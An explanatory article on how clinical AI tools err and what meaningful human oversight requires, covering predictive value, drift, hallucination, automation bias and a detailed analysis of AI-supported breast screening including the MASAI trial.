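# Fallible AI tools in medicine and the human oversight that makes them worth using

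## How clinical tools err and what human oversight means

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to inform or make decisions in patient care, or to draft or create patient records. In machine learning, developers fit a statistical model to past examples, such as scans that specialists have labelled, instead of writing the rules by hand. The model then produces outputs for new patients.

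Some of these tools analyse images, such as software that rates a thyroid lump on an ultrasound scan as probably harmless or suspicious for cancer. Others calculate a risk score from the data in a patient's record. Many hospitals use one to warn staff that an inpatient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text, and clinics use them to draft consultation notes or summarise hospital letters.

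*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts about 1,600 AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or cleared, with more in radiology than in any other field. That count leaves out many of the tools clinicians use. Emergency departments often use locally built risk scores that no regulator has reviewed (Toro-Tobon, *Clinician in the loop*, 2026), and the language models in primary care are often general-purpose products that aren't regulated as medical devices.

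All of these tools make mistakes. So do laboratory tests, bedside monitors and doctors, and hospitals keep all three.

### The argument in premises

The usual case for using fallible AI tools rests on that last observation. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Every clinical tool errs.
2. Error alone does not make a tool useless.
3. A tool adds value if, in its intended use and under oversight, it prevents more harm than it causes.

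"Intended use" means the task, patients, users and setting for which the makers designed and tested the tool. "Oversight" means whatever people do to catch, correct or stop its errors. If the premises hold, then an example of a bad error, however shocking, is not enough to decide whether to use a tool, because that decision requires counting both its harms and its benefits.

Errors are close to mathematically inevitable in any tool. MedBound Times' *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* describes research on data sets with overlapping categories, where any method makes some minimum number of errors. In its example, a set of dog records holds only age, weight and height, so two breeds of the same build look alike. Medicine has many similar cases. Early sepsis and a bad viral infection, for example, can produce the same temperature, pulse and white cell count. No software can separate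 two patients whose recorded data are identical, though a new measurement might.

The claim that error alone does not condemn a tool is more contested. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who describes himself as an optimist about AI, told Hiltzik (2026), in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, that "healthcare can't tolerate significant errors". Taken literally, that is a standard no hospital could meet. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* offers a better one, which is to compare the imperfect software with a real human expert, who also omits things and anchors on first impressions, and to ask how their errors differ. But Topol was criticizing health chatbots that companies sell directly to patients before enough testing. Because no clinician reviews what those products tell users, his objection has force as a point about oversight.

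The argument depends mostly on that condition, but nothing in it shows that any given tool meets the condition. Toro-Tobon thinks the usual way of meeting it, which is to have a clinician approve each output, rests on the fragile assumption that people already at the limit of their time and attention can reliably detect the errors of complex software. For example, a doctor might judge a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI tool rates it highly suspicious. Accepting the output may mean a needless biopsy, while overriding it means extra documentation, and liability if the software turns out to be right.

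There is also disagreement about whether AI belongs in the same class as older tools. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that the organisations that defend British doctors against negligence claims tell them to treat AI as "just another tool". Medical Protection, one of these organisations, has nevertheless described AI as "something different", an evolving system that interprets data and sometimes recommends treatment. The disagreement matters because much of the appeal of the argument for using fallible AI under human oversight comes from the comparison with older tools.

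### Errors that AI tools share with older ones

Clinical measurements can be wrong, and AI tools that rely on them inherit the errors. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen from transmitted light, becomes unreliable on cold fingers and tends to overstate the oxygen level of patients with darker skin. If red cells burst in a blood sample on the way to the laboratory, the potassium result comes back too high. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients with one AI ultrasound product. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, since pressure, focus and choice of view all change the image. The operators' own biopsy recommendations did not improve with the software (69.8% correct before, 69.2% after). Five patients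 are too few to establish a rate, but enough to show that accuracy on a tidy archive of images need not carry over to images taken in a hurry at the bedside.

Measurement error also gets into the labels from which a model learns. Gitau's *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Diagnosis requires at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample to be abnormal plasma cells, but experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells count. A model trained on one specialist's labels learns where that specialist draws the line. If developers use a majority vote instead, the labels no longer show which cells were hard to classify. A model that scores 94% on a test labeled this way agrees with the majority 94% of the time, which is useful but weaker than being correct 94% of the time.

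A tool's threshold is the score above which it raises a flag. An infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, sounds an alarm when pressure in the line suggests a blockage. If the pressure limit is low, the alarm goes off whenever the patient bends an elbow, but raising the limit means a real blockage lasts longer before anyone is alerted. Every tool that turns a number into a yes or no has this problem. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. For a given tool, moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other. Where to set it depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which is a clinical judgment that training data can't supply.

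To interpret a flag, a doctor needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine this value, because it also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. Suppose a hospital runs a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients in a ward where the condition is common, then on 1,000 in a clinic where it is rare.

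| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 200 | 10 |
| Flagged, with the condition | 180 | 9 |
| Flagged, without the condition | 80 | 99 |
| Not flagged, with the condition | 20 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

The software is the same in both settings, but most of its flags are right in the ward, while eleven of every twelve are false in the clinic. So few clinic patients have the condition that a 10% error rate among the rest produces far more false flags than true ones. Hospital sepsis alerts have this problem daily. The table's fourth row shows a less familiar effect. In the ward, 20 of the 740 unflagged patients are ill, compared with 1 of 892 in the clinic, so the absence of a flag is less reassuring in the ward.

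Overall accuracy hides all of this. In the clinic, the tool is correct for 900 of 1,000 patients, while software that never flagged anyone would be correct for 990. Gitau describes the same problem with bone marrow, where plasma cells may make up as little as 1% of a sample and a model can score well by classifying the abundant, irrelevant cells correctly. An average can also hide failure on one variant of a disease, sometimes the most aggressive one.

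Using a tool on the wrong patients, or giving it to the wrong users, is an error even if the software performs exactly as its makers measured. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, contrasts ChatGPT's score of over 95% on the US medical licensing exam with a study in which chatbots reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when interacting with real people. Doctors know the same pattern from drugs that work in a test tube but fail in the body.

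A tool's performance can also change over time, which is called drift. Laboratory analysers drift as reagents age, so technicians check them with control samples of known concentration. An AI tool can drift when the hospital buys new scanners or its patients change. It can also become outdated when nothing in the hospital has changed. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* gives the example of stents for stable chest pain, a standard treatment until a large trial called COURAGE challenged it. Many AI reference tools search the literature and write an answer from what they find, and the standard search ranks papers by how closely their wording matches the question. In the years just after such a trial, papers supporting the old treatment still outnumber those against it, so the search returns mostly outdated advice. The essay cites tests in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved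 documents contradicted each other.

Finally, users misread tools, including ones simpler than neural networks. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed an automated interpretation at the top of the page. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of printouts with a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

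### Where the comparison weakens

A wrong potassium result is either too high or too low, and doctors know the usual reasons. A hallucination, meaning fluent output from a language model that has no basis in its input or in fact, is not limited to a few familiar kinds of error. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) attributes hallucinations to the way these models predict the next word from statistical patterns in large bodies of text, a process that can produce a plausible false sentence as fluently as a true one.

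*AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* describes a case from London in the summer of 2025. A healthy man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. An AI tool had summarised the record of his hospital visit for severe tonsillitis, and the summary included type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a list of drugs with doses. It also gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as "456 Care Road". A member of staff spotted problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. A nurse noticed at a routine blood test the next day. The health service called it a one-off human error, but that is only partly right, because the check failed to catch a kind of error that no blood analyser could have produced.

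Errors like these are hard to predict as well as to bound. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning that systems that could answer expert-level questions still failed at some simpler tasks. A supervisor who sees a junior doctor handle a hard case well can infer that an easy one needs no checking, but that inference is unsafe with a language model.

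The comparison is also weak because AI tools are opaque. How a pulse oximeter works is well known, so a nurse who feels a cold hand knows to distrust the reading. An AI image reader comes with no equivalent list of warning signs. Some offer a heatmap meant to show which region led to the output, but *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cautions that a plausible heatmap does not prove that the model relied on what it highlights. The model's stated confidence may not help either. Gitau imagines a cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else; many systems report only the more likely label, so no one sees how close the two probabilities were. Modern networks also tend to be overconfident, so outputs given 95% confidence can be wrong far more often than one time in twenty. Yet the policy that US state medical boards adopted in 2024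 holds physicians accountable for decisions made with AI, while conceding that they may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) compares this policy with doctors' long-standing responsibility for decisions that draw on tests.

An opaque AI tool can still be worth using. Opacity makes a single output harder to judge by inspection, but researchers can still count how often the outputs are right. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades on the strength of trials, without a settled account of how it works.

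Counting a tool's errors, though, is informative only if the tool stays the same. In August, the FDA (2026) sought feedback on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models, in a discussion paper that sets no rules. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency notes that such devices can change through the underlying model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the guardrails. The maker of the medical product often does not own the underlying model, and The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that monitoring may have to cover that model too. A hospital that tested a tool in March may be running a different one in June under the same name. Infusion pumps also get software updates, but they do not usually depend on a general-purpose product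 that another company revises for its own reasons.

The last problem is scale. A radiologist who tends to miss one type of tumour harms their own patients, and a colleague probably has different weaknesses. If a hundred hospitals run the same software, they all miss the same type of tumour, and a second opinion from another of these hospitals is no longer independent. A *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), warns that AI can amplify existing inequities at unprecedented scale in this way. A bad batch of reagent can also cause the same error at many sites, so the difference is one of degree. One repair to the software reaches every hospital, but the fault may be invisible from any single one. If it affects one patient in 5,000, staff at a hospital with 10,000 patients a year see two cases and suspect nothing, while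 the hundred hospitals together have 200.

### Adding up the value

To say that a tool prevents more harm than it causes, one needs to know which outcomes to credit to it. Call a decision a correction if it would have been wrong without the tool and is right with it. Call it an induced error if it would have been right without the tool and is wrong with it. Then:

value = (corrections × harm avoided by each) − (induced errors × harm done by each) − cost of review

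A clinical tool's accuracy alone does not determine its value. The tool adds nothing when the clinician would also have been right, and when it is wrong and the clinician overrules it, the only loss is the time that took. A very accurate tool that only agrees with good doctors therefore has negative value, because someone still has to read its output.

In an invented example, a clinic runs 1,000 scans through an image reader. The tool leads to 30 corrections, each sparing a patient 10 days of illness, and induces 8 errors, each adding 12 days. Clinicians spend three minutes on each output, or 50 hours in all, and each hour could otherwise have prevented 2 days of illness among other patients. The net gain is 300 − 96 − 100 = 104 days of illness prevented.

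If the clinic gets busy, staff might spend one minute on each output and mostly accept it. The 30 corrections still happen, because staff only have to accept the output, and the deduction for review time falls to 33 days. But the clinicians no longer catch many of the tool's mistakes, so induced errors rise to 25. The value is now 300 − 300 − 33, a loss of 33 days, with the same software and patients.

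An experiment on an older kind of tool measured both the benefit of correct alerts and the harm of wrong ones. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. The system gave correct alerts in some cases and none in others, and in the rest it failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. Without alerts, the students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and wrong alerts raised it to 77.8%. With wrong alerts, students also withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and should always be double-checked, and the system included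 a drug reference.

If a missed danger and a withheld safe drug count equally, those figures imply that one case with wrong alerts cancelled the gain from two cases with correct ones, so the system would no longer help overall once about a third of cases carried wrong alerts. The equal weighting is crude (one of the planted errors could have been fatal), and students in a simulation are not doctors on a ward. Still, few AI tools have even this much evidence behind them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and 3 had an evaluation on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some devices may not need such a trial, but it is hard to believe that this is true of more than 1,300.

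A hospital can measure part of an AI tool's effect on its own clinicians' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then examining the changes in both directions. Without the initial decision, a case where the doctor corrected a mistake after seeing the AI result looks the same in the record as one where the doctor was right from the start.

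### Forms of oversight

In case-by-case review, a clinician checks each output before it takes effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter". Most people mean this form of oversight when they speak of a "human in the loop", and it is the only form that can stop every individual error before it reaches the patient. Each case adds to the clinician's workload. Case-by-case review also reveals almost nothing about trends, because a doctor who sees one output at a time will not notice that the error rate has gone from 2% to 4%.

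Review of flagged cases saves labour by sending people only the outputs that the software marks as uncertain or abnormal. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system of this type for prostate scans, in which the software rules out disease in clear cases, uncertain cases go to manual review, and staff can send any other case to a radiologist if, for example, the image is poor. This kind of review misses mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, so it depends on the software's stated confidence being accurate. Gitau's test for this is calibration, which means that outputs with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

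In a sampling audit, someone checks a random selection of outputs afterwards, including ones that raised no concern. An auditor who reads 300 outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1 in 100, but only a 26% chance for a fault that affects 1 in 1,000. Audits therefore find common faults with little effort but usually miss rare ones, which reports from staff and patients are better at catching. *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* (2025) argues that general practices should report AI errors through the incident reporting system they already use for human errors.

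Monitoring tracks, over many cases, how often the tool raises flags, how often clinicians override it, and what happens to the patients afterwards. These records reveal drift and silent updates. Monitoring is the institution's responsibility because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes, an individual doctor cannot inspect the training data, modify an update or detect drift alone. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) likewise divides the work among central bodies such as the FDA, the local hospital and the provider seeing the patient, but finds that much of it falls to the provider.

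Human oversight requires that someone can switch the tool off. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that those who oversee a system need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. They also need a way to work without it, because a department that has reorganised its staffing around a tool may be unable to switch it off in practice.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for oversight to be more than a formality: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Efficiency tools tend to reduce the time available for this assessment. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, arguing that review by clinicians often works as symbolic reassurance, and that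 relying on constant human attention is unrealistic in countries where each clinician has an enormous patient load. They would shift liability to the organisations that build and deploy the tools.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and authority can show automation bias, a predictable tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, despite other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes the bias as using automated cues as a substitute for "vigilant information seeking and processing" and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a student withholds a safe drug because of an alert. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag.

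Errors of omission are easier to overlook because there is no output to question. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a new nurse who sees a patient getting subtly worse but delays telling anyone because the system did not flag anything. Another nurse in the same article shows the opposite failing, alert fatigue, by reflexively dismissing the third false sepsis alert of the night. Anyone would develop alert fatigue with a positive predictive value of 8%, which means that 92 of every 100 alerts are false.

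Better software does not solve the problem. AHRQ notes that people monitor highly reliable systems less closely, so reviewers become less prepared to catch errors as errors become rarer. Language models may add to this because confident prose can convey more certainty than the content deserves. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, calls that a plausible concern that none of its studies tested directly.

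Deferring to an AI tool can be the right choice. If the tool is right more often than its reviewer, a reviewer who overrides it freely will reject corrections to their own errors. An analysis of 52 studies, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, yet fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the human and the AI working separately. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to complex reasoning tasks on which AI systems alone outperformed people who had access to the same systems. Those tasks leave out other parts of clinical work, such as examining the patient and noticing that the record is wrong, but the results are evidence against the idea that a human check can only help.

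Designers can do a little to protect clinicians' independent judgment. Gitau suggests interfaces that show confidence levels and make disagreement easy, along with a documented confirmation before an AI recommendation enters the record. A stricter rule would have clinicians commit to their own judgment before they see the output. This would protect their independence and provide the record of unaided judgments needed to calculate the tool's value, but clinicians would have to do the whole job first, losing much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

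## Breast screening: AI that decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or two to women without symptoms, and radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, look for cancers too small to feel. If something looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Radiologists find cancer in only about five of every thousand women screened.

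European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but the second reading finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading did, or roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so it would help to know in advance which mammograms would benefit from a second reading. AI can now predict this fairly well. However, an earlier attempt to help radiologists with software went badly, for reasons that still matter.

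### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of images that contained far more cancers than a clinic would see. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* describes one such test, in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a normal screening result. With the software's marks, the radiologists spotted the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without them. They also would have recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

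American clinics widely adopted the software after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for using it in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those among Medicare patients by 2008. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the national cost at over $400 million a year.

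The benefit did not appear in practice. At seven facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, radiologists found almost the same number of cancers as before (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, against 4.15), while specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity hardly differed, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was clearly lower with the software (83.3% against 89.6%). Clinics may have used it on harder cases, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup. Still, a benefit worth $400 million a year should have been detectable in half a million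 mammograms.

One reason for the failure is that the software makes so many marks. Lehman and colleagues optimistically assume that it helps a radiologist find one more cancer per 1,000 women. The radiologist would still have to look at and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. Ignoring the marks is a sensible habit when so few are right, but a radiologist who does so won't benefit from the mark that points to a real cancer.

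The other reason is that the lack of a mark reassured radiologists, even though the marks themselves carried too little information to be much use. In a reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it.

Average figures may also have hidden a difference between readers. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best, according to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026).

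### How the MASAI trial worked

Newer AI tools can rate a whole mammogram as well as mark spots on it, and clinics can use these ratings to allocate radiologists' time. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden tested this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

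In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial product called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software produced no score, two radiologists read the mammogram as in the control group.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the researchers told the radiologists to read the image first and turn the marks on afterwards. When the software placed a mammogram in the riskiest 1%, the radiologists were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They made every final decision, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years'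 experience could read alone.

Lång and colleagues give a breakdown by score for the first 80,000 participants, half of whom were in the AI group:

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

So the second radiologist read only 7% of the mammograms, but those contained 85% of the cancers that the group's radiologists found.

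The table includes only cancers found at screening, so it cannot prove that a low score is safe. If a score of 3 led a radiologist to relax and miss a tumour, the first row would not include that tumour. It would probably appear later as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. For both reasons, the researchers made the interval cancer rate the trial's main outcome.

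### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from the two years after screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
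|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 participants.

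The software was good at flagging suspicious mammograms, but radiologists still had to decide which women to recall, and they often overruled it. Among the first 80,000 participants, the software placed 490 mammograms in the highest-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, and 136 of the women recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls to the 861 in the AI group, an increase of about a third. Some of the 301 women may have had a cancer that the radiologists dismissed, but most of the extra recalls would have been false alarms. Avoiding those false alarms is a large part of why specificity held up.

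### Why "12% fewer" is not an established reduction

The trial mainly tested whether cutting the reading so sharply would lead to more missed cancers. Given the work saved, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. This is called a non-inferiority trial because it tests whether the new method is no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

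There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. With so few cases, chance could easily have shifted that ratio. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method narrowly passed because the upper end is below 1.20, but the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

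Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reported "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers. The women screened with AI support did have fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but this is not good evidence that the next 100,000 would see a reduction. In a passage that Hall (2026) quotes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". The same caution applies to the 27% drop in aggressive subtypes, which rests on 43 cases against 59.

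The statistical evidence is stronger for the increases in cancers found and in sensitivity, but their value depends on which cancers the radiologists found. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms within two years, those two numbers should have been much closer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have caused symptoms later, in which case the women gained time, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused illness is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women because they have surgery or other treatment they didn't need. Every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, so the increase doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

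Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had no more of them than the control group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group), and the number of tumours over 2 cm barely changed (44 against 48). MASAI covered only one round of screening, so settling whether the AI helped to catch dangerous cancers early would require following the women through later rounds. If it did, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in those rounds.

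The setting was also narrow. A single unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, using one make of X-ray machine and one version of one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in the first report had more than five years' experience. They recalled about 2% of women, compared with about 9% in the American clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied, so a clinic with a very different recall rate could get a different result from the same software. The researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity.

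### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Radiologists working with AI look much worse in laboratory experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For the next 40 mammograms, the researchers had planted 12 wrong suggestions.

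Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the advice was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These numbers are alarming, but they need some qualifications. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The comparison is also between right and wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. And a wrong rating can overstate the risk rather than miss a cancer. The inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated it.

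*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same readers performed with and without a real AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read them again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on those images slightly less often when they used AI.

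On the false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one healthy woman's mammogram on which the software had placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and two did so with it. Perhaps a low score beside a shadow reassured readers who would otherwise have worried about it. If so, the same reassurance was harmful when a woman did have cancer.

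Automation bias clearly affects experienced readers as well as beginners, although a study of ten readers and 60 selected images cannot show how often it occurs in a clinic. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a separate experiment in Milan in which readers also followed wrong AI advice, given deliberately, in about a third of cases.

### How both results can be true

The experimenters chose how often the AI was wrong. In the set of 40 that Dratsch and colleagues used, 30% of suggestions were wrong, and in the British experiment the software had erred on 28 of the 60 images. In MASAI, the radiologists encountered the software's errors at their natural rate. False alarms were common, but low scores on visible cancers were rare.

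The tool's value then depends on whether its flags help readers find more cancers than its misses lead them to overlook. Suppose that 100 women with cancer attend screening and that, as in the British experiment, readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points for cancers the AI misses. If the AI misses 15 of the 100, the readers lose about 5 cancers. They break even if the AI's flags raise their sensitivity for the other 85 by 6 percentage points. If the AI misses 40, they lose about 13 cancers, and its flags would have to add 21 points on the remaining 60. Readers with the same bias could therefore find more cancers with the first tool than they would unaided, but fewer with the second. The 32-point figure comes from a small set of hand-picked cases, so it may be too high for ordinary screening, but the same reasoning applies with a lower figure.

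A programme deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know the net effect, which only a trial like MASAI can measure. The experiments are more informative about a woman whose cancer the software scores as low risk. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist reads her mammogram, and that radiologist has already seen a score suggesting that nothing is there.

Lång and colleagues hoped the score would make radiologists more alert when the risk was high and less inclined to recall healthy women when it was low. They concluded that the AI did not seem to have introduced harmful automation bias, since the false positive rate had not changed. But that rate can only reveal whether radiologists accepted too many of the software's flags. If low scores had made them careless, there would have been more interval cancers. The later figures rule out a rise of more than about 18%, but not a smaller one.

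MASAI's design gave some protection against bias, because the radiologists read each image before turning on the marks and the riskiest mammograms still had two readers. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers tested the whole arrangement at once, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. MASAI also did not test what happens when a clinic buys the same software and shows the marks immediately.

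### Keeping the AI's opinion separate

In another arrangement, the AI acts as an independent reader, and the radiologist does not see its opinion during the first reading. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a Stockholm study by Dembrower and colleagues in which one radiologist plus AI performed as well as two radiologists. A later study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), tested a similar idea on the past records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres. Human readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI was non-inferior to using two human readers on both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5%. Long-term follow-up of the women is a strength of the study, but it did not test the AI in a live service.

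Radiologists who read independently of the AI may find fewer cancers than those who see its information. Hernström and colleagues note that the Stockholm study and one in Hungary found only 4–5% more cancers with AI, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that the difference may be due to the software and to MASAI's radiologists seeing the AI's information as they read. If the second explanation is right, some of MASAI's benefit came from the same openness to influence that misled the radiologists in the experiments. No randomised trial has yet compared the two arrangements using the same software.

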